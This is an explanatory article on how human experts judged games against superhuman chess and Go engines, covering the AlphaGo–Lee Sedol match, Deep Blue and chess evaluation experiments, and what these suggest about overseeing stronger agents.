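# What human play against superhuman game engines shows about overseeing stronger strategists

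## Chess and Go engines, and how strength and position are measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice or hidden cards. An engine is a program that plays a board game and can also score any position or move in it. The best engines for both games are now superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the best human players, though they do not necessarily play perfectly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that by the early 2000s, top players admitted they could not outplay the best chess engines running on an ordinary PC. In Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

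The games have therefore left a long record of people trying to follow an agent much better than they are at the task. This record interests people who work on AI safety because they expect to need overseers, who must judge or direct an agent stronger at the task than they are.

A good club player plays chess against a far stronger opponent without knowing who or what it is. After fifteen moves, both sides have the same pieces and her king looks safe. Ten moves later she is a pawn down and isn't sure how she lost it. She resigns at move 40. The game raises the question of what she could have known at each stage.

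She had to judge four things: who was ahead, whether a given move was good (including any move someone advised her to play), how strong her opponent was, and how reliable her own judgements were. She could easily be right about one and wrong about another. She might see that she was losing but have no idea which move was the mistake. She might recognise a master within ten moves and still misread the position, even while feeling quite certain about it.

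Her assessment at move 15 is a live judgement, meaning that she makes it during play without seeing an engine's score. If she goes through the game that evening with an engine running, she will probably find the losing move within a minute, but that engine-assisted judgement is poor evidence of what she could have worked out at the board.

### The rules of Go in brief

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move afterwards. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty intersection next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty intersections is safe, because the opponent can never fill both. Much of the skill is in judging early which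 groups will survive, and misjudging one large group can decide the game.

In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the players then count the score. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with a handicap of extra stones, usually between two and nine. Chess players give a handicap by removing a pawn or a piece from the stronger side.

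### How engines search and score

Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the basic design of game-playing programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. One part of the program looks ahead, and another part scores the positions it reaches. The look-ahead forms a search tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for each legal move, and further branches for the replies. In the classical method, minimax, the program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, choosing the best move for its own side and assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

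A chess engine can search every possible move only a few turns ahead because the tree of positions grows so quickly. A player has 20 possible moves at the start and often 30 or 40 later on. At 30 moves a turn, a full tree only eight half-moves deep ends in about 656 billion positions. The developers of Stockfish, a free program that is currently the strongest chess engine on ordinary processors, put the practical limit of a full search at eight or perhaps ten half-moves. Stockfish gets much further by pruning, which means dropping branches that look poor. It also searches doubtful branches less deeply and forcing ones, such as checks, more deeply. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per turn on average, which gives some 640 million positions, about a thousandth of the full eight-deep tree. Because it discards more than 90% of the moves, it sometimes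 misses a short forced checkmate that a full search would have found.

Minimax never worked well in Go, which has far more possible moves than chess and no simple count of material for scoring positions. Plaat describes two steps that improved Go programs. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples the tree of possible moves instead of trying to cover it, and AlphaGo then combined that search with neural networks. Its value network estimates the probability of winning from a given position, and a second network proposes plausible moves.

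To choose a move, a program of this type repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position, at each step picking a move that has done well so far or one that it has hardly tried. When it reaches a new position, it adds the value network's estimate there to the running average of every move along the path. If a move starts with an estimate of 60% and the next two positions beneath it come out at 52% and 38%, its average falls to 50%, and the search will start to try other moves. Each position examined this way counts as a visit, and when the budget of visits runs out, the program plays the move with the most. With only one visit, it plays without searching ahead. More visits generally make a program stronger, so a claim about how well a Go program plays means little without the number of visits.

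The networks learn largely through self-play, in which the program plays games against itself. Training then adjusts the networks to better predict who won and which moves the search chose. The improved networks produce better games, which are used for further training. AlphaGo also learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules. In chess, it reached the level of the 2017 version of Stockfish after four hours of training. Anyone overseeing such a program sees its estimate of 62% without any reasons, because nobody wrote them down. The value network was also trained only on the kinds of position that arose in its training games, so its accuracy on other kinds is uncertain.

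### What an evaluation means

An evaluation is an engine's score of a position. Go programs usually give it as a win probability. Chess engines traditionally give it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 once meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, +100 now means that the side ahead has a 50% chance of winning and will otherwise almost always draw. A score of zero means an almost certain draw.

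Those chances describe Stockfish playing against an equally strong copy of itself. Between people the same lead is worth a good deal less. A user of the chess site Lichess, in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, set Stockfish's curve beside the formula that the site itself uses:

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208 \times \text{centipawns}}}$$

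The Lichess formula converts an evaluation of +100 centipawns to a win percentage of 59%, and does not reach 75% until about +300. Stockfish's curve gives about 75% at +100 if a draw counts as half a win. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, points out in slides at the University at Buffalo that centipawn values are particular to each program and can be rescaled freely as long as the moves stay in the same order. The meaning of a finding such as "players failed to notice a disadvantage of 150 centipawns" therefore depends on which engine, and which version of it, did the scoring.

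### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

An evaluation scores a position. For players, chess uses the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that its inventor Arpad Elo scaled so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 100 points, 10 to the power −0.25 is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 64%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and 700 points gives 98%. Elo could have used other constants than 10 and 400. As Lichess explains, he picked these so that the new numbers would roughly match a scale that players already knew. After each game the system compares the actual result with the expected one and moves both ratings in proportion to the difference.

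Expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it differs from the chance of winning. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position, winning 28 and drawing 72. It scored 64 out of 100, which the formula converts to a lead of only 100 rating points, even though Stockfish never won a game. Top engines draw with each other so often that testers commonly start games from lopsided openings to get some decisive results.

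Magnus Carlsen is currently the best human player. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), a report on the international chess federation's December list, gives his rating as 2804, his lowest since 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Stockfish was rated about 3650 in November 2026 on the main list of CCRL, a volunteer group that plays engines against each other. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the 846-point difference would give Carlsen roughly one point in 130 games under the rating formula.

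But the two numbers are not on the same scale. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players who produced it, and Lichess similarly warns its users about comparing ratings across websites. Even one engine's ratings can differ between lists from the same group. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 on the list for another shuffled variant, a difference of 264 points.

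The human and engine rating scales are also hard to connect. The formula gives an infinite rating difference *d* for a score of 100%. To get a finite estimate, a person would have to play Stockfish long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins, which is why its developers consider the task almost impossible. Go has a different problem, because its professional ranks stop at 9 dan. The Chinese Go association gave AlphaGo that rank, which placed it level with the professionals it was beating.

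A handicap partly solves this problem by making the results less one-sided and therefore more informative. In August 2014 Nakamura, then the world's fifth highest-rated player, played two games as White against Stockfish 5, which started each game a pawn down. He lost one and drew the other. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a pawn was already too little to offset the engine's advantage, and Stockfish has improved a great deal since.

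### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Elo's formula forecasts a player's score from the two players' ratings, which summarize their past results. It does not use the moves they played. A club player facing an opponent rated 700 points higher can expect about two points from a hundred games.

She cannot reliably predict the opponent's moves. If she could, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. She will guess some moves, such as an obvious recapture, but the ones that beat her are mostly ones she would not have found. So she can be confident about the outcome without knowing which moves will lead to it, and this is normal for a much weaker player.

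A player who knows that she is facing Stockfish can say "I am losing" at move 15 and nearly always be right without looking at the board. Her answer reflects her knowledge of the opponent's strength, so it isn't evidence that she can read the position. An experiment on how well people judge positions during play has to separate that knowledge from the ability to read the board, for instance by hiding the opponent's identity or by using positions in which the stronger side is behind.

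A rating averages over the opponents in the pool, so its forecast holds for opponents who play more or less like those in the pool. It doesn't apply to someone who has found a weakness in a particular program.

### The engine as referee

Chess and Go engines give researchers a standard for checking a person's judgement, which is missing in most fields where experts disagree. When a player judges which side is ahead, researchers can compare her answer with the engine's evaluation. They measure the quality of a move by the difference between its score and that of the best alternative, and the average of those losses over many moves gives a rough estimate of a player's strength. They can also test her self-knowledge by counting how many of the judgements she called 80% certain agree with the engine's evaluation.

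Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, used an engine to assess moves from a set of more than 215,000, played in about 3,600 games between professional-level players. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which were likely memorized, and checked whether each remaining move was the engine's first choice. In slow games, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing that move. This result compares moves by the same player in the same game, and it held after controlling for time left on the clock and how hard the position was for a computer. The most likely explanation is that players think longest about the positions they understand least, not that thinking makes their moves worse. If so, a player's own hesitation is a usable warning that her judgement is about to be poor.

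Sunde and colleagues admit that the engine is an imperfect standard, but defend using it because engines are so much stronger than even the best humans. That seems right for most purposes. When a grandmaster and Stockfish disagree about a move, and Stockfish has had time to search, it is almost always the better bet.

An engine's score estimates only how the game should go if both sides reply well from here on. In a lost position, setting a trap may be the best practical choice against a fallible opponent, but the engine will mark the move as a mistake. Checking only whether a move matches the engine's first choice is a harsher test, because it also fails a player whose move is almost as good.

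The engine used to judge moves can also be wrong. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over the previous version and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost, so some of the older version's evaluations must have been mistaken. In the final of a 2019 engine tournament, Stockfish blundered and lost a seven-piece ending that exhaustive databases list as a draw. Such databases are exact, but they cover only the last stage of a game. Before that stage, people usually check one engine against another, and the two may share errors. Stockfish 19, for example, was trained on positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, one of its main rivals. Such errors hardly matter for grading humans, but they matter much more for grading other engines. Superhuman Go programs misjudge some positions that an amateur can read correctly.

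## Live matches: what experts thought while the machine was winning

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Each side had two hours plus some overtime. White received 7.5 points to make up for moving second, and the half point ruled out draws. Professional players commented on each game for a live audience without seeing the program's evaluation, while DeepMind's staff watched that evaluation change in another room, so the match produced two sets of judgements about the same positions.

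### Forecasts from the Fan Hui games

AlphaGo had played one professional before, the European champion Fan Hui, whom it beat 5–0 in October 2015 in a match that DeepMind kept secret until January. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected the first reactions. Fan had expected to win, and the referee, Toby Manning, had expected him to as well. When Manning played through the games, he couldn't tell from the moves which side was the computer, though he thought it used its time differently from a person. Fan said that if nobody had told him, he might have taken his opponent for a slightly strange but very strong human.

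People could now base their forecasts on the five games, and most still backed Lee. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the program that solved draughts, would have bet on the human, comparing AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. Many professionals believed AlphaGo would not win, according to the engineering association IEEE (2016). Lee himself recalled expecting to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1 (NPR, 2016). In the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, one amateur judged the play in the games to be at about the level of a strong trainee professional in Asia.

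The forecasters may have read the Fan Hui games quite well. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a Go school's look back, describes the early AlphaGo as playing familiar openings and making mistakes, which is partly why its victory alarmed so few people. But the program trained for another five months, and nobody outside DeepMind could see how much it had improved. After Lee's first loss, the professional Cho Hanseung said it was much stronger than it had been against Fan. The forecasters' main error was probably judging a program that was still changing by its old games.

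### Game 1 from two rooms

Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, was a commentator on DeepMind's English broadcast. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes the scene in the company's own room. Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, was sitting with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. About three hours into the game, Chouard saw Hassabis pass his phone to other Google executives, who smiled. The technical staff were following AlphaGo's evaluation, and Silver had already whispered that it looked good. Towards the end, Redmond still called the game "very close", while Hassabis shook his head. Lee resigned three and a half hours into the game.

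DeepMind's programmers knew the result half an hour before Redmond did because they could read a number that he couldn't see. They were much weaker Go players than he was, and they told reporters later that week that they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves.

Redmond may have misjudged the games more than his words suggest. In an online discussion that week, a viewer of the first two broadcasts recalled that Redmond had seemed to expect a clear win for Lee in game 1 and was surprised when Lee resigned. Another viewer remembered a different professional, Myungwan Kim, reaching the right conclusion sooner during one of those games. These are fans' recollections, but they suggest that experts of the same rank judged the games differently, and that the official broadcast alone doesn't reliably show what professionals in general could see.

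Lee said he had made a mistake early on and carried the burden of it through the game. He said in GBH's *A.I. Program From Google Beats Human World Champ In Game Of Go* (2016) that he had not expected AlphaGo to play so perfectly. If he felt behind from an early stage, he was judging the game better than the commentators. However, he gave this account after losing, when early doubts are easy to remember.

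Some spectators tried to judge the game from AlphaGo's behaviour. In the live forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, an amateur said that he and his friends took its quiet, endgame-like moves as a sign that its estimate of winning was already high. A stronger amateur replied that plenty of fighting remained, and that one of the supposedly quiet moves was a skilful attack on a corner. The first amateur's conclusion turned out to be right, but he reached it for the wrong reason if the stronger player was right about the move.

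### Move 37 and the rest of game 2

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid that because it gives the opponent solid territory along the edge in exchange for vague influence over the centre. Most professionals would not have considered the move. Lee took an unusually long time to answer it. Redmond called it creative and unique, and said after the game that AlphaGo had played dangerous-looking moves and made them work.

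The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) says that move 37 was apparently the turning point, a description probably influenced by hindsight. Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate grew more confident in the second half of the game, and move 37 came long before the middle of the 211-move game. The professional An Younggil, who reviewed the game for a Go website, thought that the lead changed hands several times after move 37. The reactions do show that strong players couldn't tell from the move itself whether it was good. They came to admire it as the game went on, and most of them wrote about it after they knew who had won.

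According to Hassabis, the commentators kept changing their minds in the second half about who was winning. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match* (2016) quotes Lee as saying at the press conference afterward that he had never felt ahead. The viewer who had watched both broadcasts also remembered Redmond conceding, well before the end, that AlphaGo was winning, so the confusion may not have lasted as long as the usual accounts suggest.

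Hassabis also admitted that his team had not been very confident towards the end because the professionals kept wavering. The team could see AlphaGo's estimate on the screen, but still let the doubts of weaker players lower their trust in it. This was a mistake in game 2, though it would have been a reasonable precaution in game 4.

One late move, 167, looked to commentators like a plain blunder that gave Lee a fighting chance. An suggested that such slack moves might be better understood as a "declaration of victory". AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. One of its creators explained that it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. A player used to human opponents interprets giving away points as a sign of trouble, but the program may be simplifying a won game.

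Game 3 was much easier to follow. Andrew Jackson, who commentated for the American Go Association, thought the outcome was decided by move 35, and An considered move 31 the losing move. Lee attacked repeatedly but gained too little, and he resigned at move 176. Strong players could apparently see that AlphaGo was winning when it won clearly.

### Game 4 and the estimate that failed to fall

By the middle of game 4, commentators had begun to regard Lee's position as lost. At move 78, he played a stone into a narrow gap between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Gu Li, one of China's best players, said he had not foreseen it and called it a divine move.

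AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was about 70% at move 79 and then "dived" at move 87, according to tweets by Hassabis that NPR quoted. He had first written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then clarified that he meant only the output of the value network. He dated the program's mistake to move 79, so the estimate stayed too high for eight moves, four by each side, and would have badly misled anyone relying on it during that time.

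A likely cause is the way the program divides up its search. A player in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* wrote that Hassabis had said in an interview that AlphaGo gave Lee's move less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. The player guessed that this figure came from the network that proposes plausible moves. If so, the search would have barely examined the move before Lee played it, and would have had little analysis to draw on afterwards. Even after Lee played it, the program evidently took several more moves to find the lines that mattered.

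From move 87 AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves. IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* reports that the commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or an unusual strategy that would bring another win. After Lee's three defeats they had good reason to doubt their own judgement, but that doubt made them reluctant to say, correctly, that the moves were bad. AlphaGo resigned at move 180, once its estimated chance of winning had dropped below 20%.

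Later analysts have questioned whether move 78 works. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018), a forum thread, one player reported Myungwan Kim's view that the move fails if Black answers on a particular point next to the one AlphaGo chose. Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, apparently missed that answer too. In a post of the same title on another site, a user who ran it on the position found that its replies matched AlphaGo's even after a million simulated lines of play. It first departed from the game at move 83, where it changed its preferred move after 1.7 million lines. However, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a Go analysis site, reports that the newer program KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78.

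KataGo confidently misjudges some other kinds of position, but here its analysis matches a strong professional's. Move 78 was therefore probably a trap that a better program would have escaped. Lee still deserved the win, because he found a problem that AlphaGo could not solve. The commentators who called the move brilliant were right about its effect on the game, but if they meant that it worked against best play, they were probably wrong.

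### Game 5 and the apparent blunder

Lee said after game 4 that he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). Game 5 at first seemed to confirm this. Fan Hui, whom DeepMind had beaten and then brought in to help explain the program, later reviewed the game with the 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Their commentaries on the match include the assessments AlphaGo made during play (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*).

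AlphaGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 56% after move 26. At move 58, it made an exchange in the lower right that killed a group of its own stones. Several live commentators had already found a better line for it. The audience thought the machine was failing. Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*, an eyewitness account, reports that all the analysts agreed that it had made multiple errors and that some people laughed.

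But Fan, Gu and Zhou report in *Game 5* that AlphaGo's data showed its estimate had barely moved. They agreed that the exchange was foolish as local play, but thought White was by no means behind on the whole board, since the dead stones still had uses. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, yet Fan describes Lee as pleased at that point because of his gains from the captured stones. At move 79 Lee retreated to safety. They think he would have pushed out into the centre nine times out of ten, and they blame a false sense of being ahead. AlphaGo's estimate rose to 76% at move 80 and 84% at move 90, by which time Lee had realised he was in trouble.

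This would be a striking case of a misjudged position causing a bad move, but it depends on Fan's reading of Lee's face during the game and on his explanation of the move months later, when he could see AlphaGo's numbers.

Other observers' accounts of the game differed from AlphaGo's estimates. The British Go Association's report has Lee "a little ahead" after his invasion of the lower left corner, which began at move 107. AlphaGo's estimate was 86% just before the invasion and 92% at move 144. Redmond, in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), said it was difficult to tell when AlphaGo was ahead or behind. Even Hassabis, speaking after the game, repeated the commentators' account that the program had made an early mistake and caught up. Lee was about two and a half points behind when he resigned at move 280.

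An and his co-reviewer David Ormerod thought that Lee had taken the lead in game 5 by move 58 and that the game was level again at move 90, when AlphaGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was 84%. AlphaGo's eventual win is consistent with either assessment, and its estimate isn't reliable enough to show who was right. The estimate had been badly wrong two days earlier, and in 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the one that played Lee by 100 games to none. Resolving the disagreement would require a much stronger engine's evaluation of game 5 at those moves.

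### Setting the verdicts side by side

| Point in the match | Experts without the estimate | AlphaGo's estimate | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, last half hour | Redmond: "very close" | High enough that staff were sure of winning | AlphaGo was ahead; Ormerod puts the losing move at 129 of 186 |
| Game 2, second half | Commentators kept changing their minds | Increasingly confident of a win | Lee was more than 10 points behind when he resigned |
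| Game 4, moves 78 and 79 | Lee had looked lost; then a brilliant move | About 70% | Move 78 fails against the right reply; KataGo keeps a comfortable lead |
| Game 4, from move 87 | Mistakes, or perhaps a strategy | Fell sharply | The moves were very bad, and Lee led by move 92 |
| Game 5, moves 58 to 68 | AlphaGo had blundered | Barely changed, then above 70% | Disputed: Fan and colleagues say White was not behind, An and Ormerod that Lee led |
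| Game 5, moves 107 to 144 | Lee a little ahead, or too hard to say | 86% rising to 92% | AlphaGo won by a small margin |

Games 1 and 2 are good evidence that some of the best-qualified people in the world can watch a stronger player winning and fail to see it. One clear case is enough to support that claim, but the record is too limited to show how often this happens. It covers one match against one program, and many of the live verdicts come from a single commentator. People also remembered and repeated the surprising verdicts and mostly forgot the unremarkable ones from game 3. Estimating the frequency would require the same experts to judge positions at fixed points in many games.

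Public remarks are also an imperfect record of what people believed. Redmond was working on DeepMind's own broadcast, and a commentator has good reasons not to tell viewers, with an hour still to play, that a national hero has lost. Google's official notes describe game 1 as neck-and-neck throughout, although its executives had been smiling at the phone well before the end. Lee's praise for AlphaGo's near-perfect play in game 2 may have been the courtesy of a gracious loser. After game 5 he was more combative and said he did not feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him. Politeness could explain why Redmond avoided calling the result, but not his surprise at the resignation, if the viewer remembered it correctly, or why DeepMind's staff took the commentators' doubts in game 2 seriously.

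The main complication is that "very close" may have been true. In Go, a player can be a point and a half behind with no way left to gain two points, and the game is then both close and lost. Redmond's remark in game 1 was about the margin, while Hassabis was looking at the probability of winning. Because AlphaGo didn't optimize for the margin, its games would tend to look closer than they were. This probably explains some of the disagreement in games 1 and 5, but it is a poor explanation for game 2, where the final gap was more than 10 points and the commentators were unsure who was ahead.

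### Sixty online games and half a point

At the end of December 2016 an unknown player called Magister, soon renamed Master, began beating professionals on two Asian Go servers. Over a week it won 60 games and lost none. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to it three times, and Park Junghwan lost five times.

Many people quickly suspected that Master was a program, mainly because it hardly rested. CWI's *AlphaGo*, a Dutch research institute's record of the program's games, shows it starting ten games in a little over five hours on the first evening. Most of the games allowed 20 or 30 seconds a move, so its opponents had little time to study its style. They also knew by then that a program could beat Lee Sedol, so a program was an obvious explanation for an unbeatable stranger. Confirmation came only after the 59th win, when the chatroom learned that Aja Huang of DeepMind was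 at the controls. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether professionals can recognise a superhuman player from its moves. It isn't a clean test of surprise either, because DeepMind had privately told Ke Jie in advance who Master was.

Master won all 60 games, which would happen about once in a billion billion attempts if it were only as strong as its opponents. Of those games, 45 ended by resignation, one on time, and the other 14 by counting. The median margin in those 14 was 2.5 points and the largest was 7.5, and two games were decided by half a point. Anyone looking only at those margins would have guessed that Master was only slightly better than its opponents.

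Ke Jie's later match shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The day after Lee's first loss, a headline on the Chinese site Sina, cited in a UBC essay on the match, reported that Ke gave himself a 60–70% chance against the program. He never played that version. In May 2017 he played the stronger version behind Master in Wuzhen, losing the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and the other two by resignation. The program had already beaten him three times online, so the half-point margin is weak evidence of the difference in strength.

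The clearest example of AlphaGo giving up points it didn't need is its game at the Wuzhen event against a team of five Chinese professionals. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained them one or two points. The program gave up many more, because it was far enough ahead to win anyway. In a separate game between two pairs, each a professional with AlphaGo as a partner, the program on Gu Li's side suggested resigning. He refused at first, then agreed when it suggested this again some moves later. He may have doubted its estimate that they were losing, or just wanted to play on in front of a crowd.

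In 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Lantz's *Go Lives* reports that he lost the first and won the other two. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that a lead of about one move is enough for the best human to compete with the engine.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

The Go commentators mostly underrated the machine, but in 1997 Garry Kasparov overrated IBM's Deep Blue in at least one position. He had beaten it 4–2 the year before and won the first game of the rematch. In game 2 Deep Blue could have won two pawns by force, as a typical program of the time would have done. Instead it played to shut down his counterplay, and its 37th move, a quiet bishop move, left him with a lost position. Kasparov thought this too sophisticated for a computer and accused IBM of letting a grandmaster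 intervene.

Kasparov resigned after move 45. The next morning his friends told him that the final position was a draw. He could have sacrificed material for perpetual check, in which one side keeps giving check and the other can never escape. He had this chance only because Deep Blue had just moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov was one of the best calculators in chess history, so we need to explain why he didn't even try the line. Perhaps he assumed that a machine capable of the bishop move would not have missed a simple series of checks. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can verify it.

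A better-known story concerns game 1, which Kasparov won. Deep Blue's 44th move made no obvious sense. By some accounts, a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it fell back on a fail-safe. In the popular version, Kasparov took the move as evidence of extremely deep planning and went into game 2 afraid of the machine. The story is suspiciously neat, and it relies on people's later recollections of the fault and of Kasparov's reaction. His accusation after game 2 was about different moves, which were good. His resignation in that game is firmer evidence, because the moves are on record and others could analyse the position.

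Deep Blue was also barely stronger than Kasparov, if at all. It won the rematch by 3½–2½, so the case is less relevant to superhuman engines than the AlphaGo games are. Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion who tied an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, may have made a similar mistake. He resigned the sixth game believing that he was lost, and later analysis suggested that he might have held a draw. Both cases came to light because other people analysed these famous games afterwards, but a player who resigns a drawn position in an ordinary game may never find out.

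## Experiments on judging a position or an opponent

An experimenter can put the same question to many players, choose the positions and hide the opponent's identity. Live commentary lacks these controls, so it can't show how often experts misread a game. In one of the two most relevant chess experiments, players judged positions from other people's games, and in the other, players judged the opponent they were playing.

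### Five seconds to judge a position

*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) tested 63 players rated from about 2000, already the level of a strong tournament player, to over 2800. Eight were rated above 2700, a level only 39 people in the world had reached at the time. Each player saw 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each. After each one, the screen went blank and the player rated the position on a seven-step scale used in chess books, from a decisive advantage for Black through equality to a decisive advantage for White.

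The commercial engine Fritz 12 supplied the reference answers. The researchers numbered the steps from −3 to +3 and measured error as the distance between the player's answer and Fritz's. A player who called a position equal when Fritz gave White a clear advantage had an error of two.

| Group | Players | Mean rating | Mean error (steps) | Improvement on always answering "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
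| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 | 32% |

Rating explained 44% of the variance in error between players. Stronger players took no longer to answer, so their better results did not come from extra time after the board disappeared.

The last column needs a baseline, which follows from the design. Each of the seven levels was the right answer for eight of the 56 positions. Someone who ignored the board and answered "equal" every time would therefore have a mean error of

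$$\frac{3+2+1+0+1+2+3}{7} = \frac{12}{7} \approx 1.71$$

Someone who picked one of the seven answers at random would have an average error of 16/7, or about 2.29 steps. All four groups did much better than that, but the candidate masters beat the strategy of always answering "equal" by only 0.13 of a step. Chassy and colleagues fitted a regression line, error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × rating, which reaches 1.71, the error from always answering "equal", at a rating of about 1990. If the line holds below the range they tested, which is a large assumption, an ordinary club player with five seconds to look would do no better than that strategy. The same line predicts perfect judgement at a rating of 4366, far above any human's.

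The constant answer is a demanding baseline because it is never more than three steps off, while a player who picks the wrong side in a decisive position can be off by six. The candidate masters' answers therefore contained more information than the 8% suggests. But large errors also harm an overseer who acts on a quick verdict, so the comparison is fair for this purpose.

Another calculation gives a rough idea of whether the players could at least see who was ahead. A player who always named the right side and always recognised equal positions, but guessed the size of each advantage at random, would have a mean error of 16/21, or about 0.76. The world-class players averaged 1.17, so in a fair number of positions even they almost certainly picked the wrong side or disagreed with Fritz about whether either side had an advantage.

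Players were more accurate in simple positions with about 16 pieces (mean error 1.31) than in complex ones with about 25 (mean error 1.50). Chassy and colleagues take this as evidence that experts build an impression of the whole board from smaller familiar patterns, which takes longer when there are more pieces. This is a problem for an overseer because stronger players often gain their advantage in crowded middlegame positions.

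Errors also grew as positions became more lopsided. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts have little reason to study positions that are already won or lost, but they allow that the small number of positions at each level may have produced the pattern. The scale itself probably explains much of it, because there is more room for error when the right answer is at one end. Random answers would be off by 1.71 steps on average when the right answer is "equal" and by 3 steps when it is a decisive advantage. A player who hedges towards the middle would also make larger errors at the ends. So the finding doesn't mean that players are worse at seeing who is ahead when the lead is large.

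### What more time might change

Five seconds is very short by the standards of a serious game. Chassy and colleagues mention earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose players spent about three minutes getting their bearings in a new position before they started to analyse moves. A player in her own game has also watched the position develop from the first move and thought about most of it on earlier turns. The experiment measured first impressions, as intended, and a considered judgement during a game should usually be better.

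In 1979 the psychologist Dennis Holding gave players three minutes to evaluate each position, and in 1981 Neil Charness gave players ten seconds to evaluate endgames. Chassy and colleagues report that better players gave better evaluations in both studies, but that every participant was rated below 2000. Holding's players had more time than the experts in the 2023 study but were less skilled, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of thinking time from the effect of skill.

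Studies of move choice offer some indirect evidence. One group of researchers found that masters chose moves as good in about five seconds as in two minutes, while weaker club players chose worse moves in the shorter time. Another group gave players five minutes and found that in complex positions everyone tended to improve on their first idea. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) describe a master's instant evaluation as a first approximation. They think that it is enough for speed chess or for playing many weaker opponents at once, but that professional play also needs search and careful evaluation of the positions the search reaches. Playing an opponent stronger than any professional presumably requires at least as much search and evaluation.

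Another weakness is the use of Fritz 12 to score the answers. It was more than a decade old when the study appeared, and a current engine would probably move some of the 56 positions to a different step. Where Fritz was wrong, the experiment penalised players for correct answers, which probably hurt the strongest players most. Rescoring the original answers with a recent version of Stockfish would show how much this matters.

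The scale also adds some error. A player who draws the line between a small advantage and a clear one in a different place from Fritz will be one step off on the scale, even if she reads the position the same way. Chess books also have symbols for an unclear position and for compensation, which means that one side has given up material in return for active pieces or an attack. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, a paper on training engines from such symbols, leaves out both because writers use them inconsistently. Omitting them makes sense for training an engine, but in an experiment with people it removes the option of honestly answering "I can't tell".

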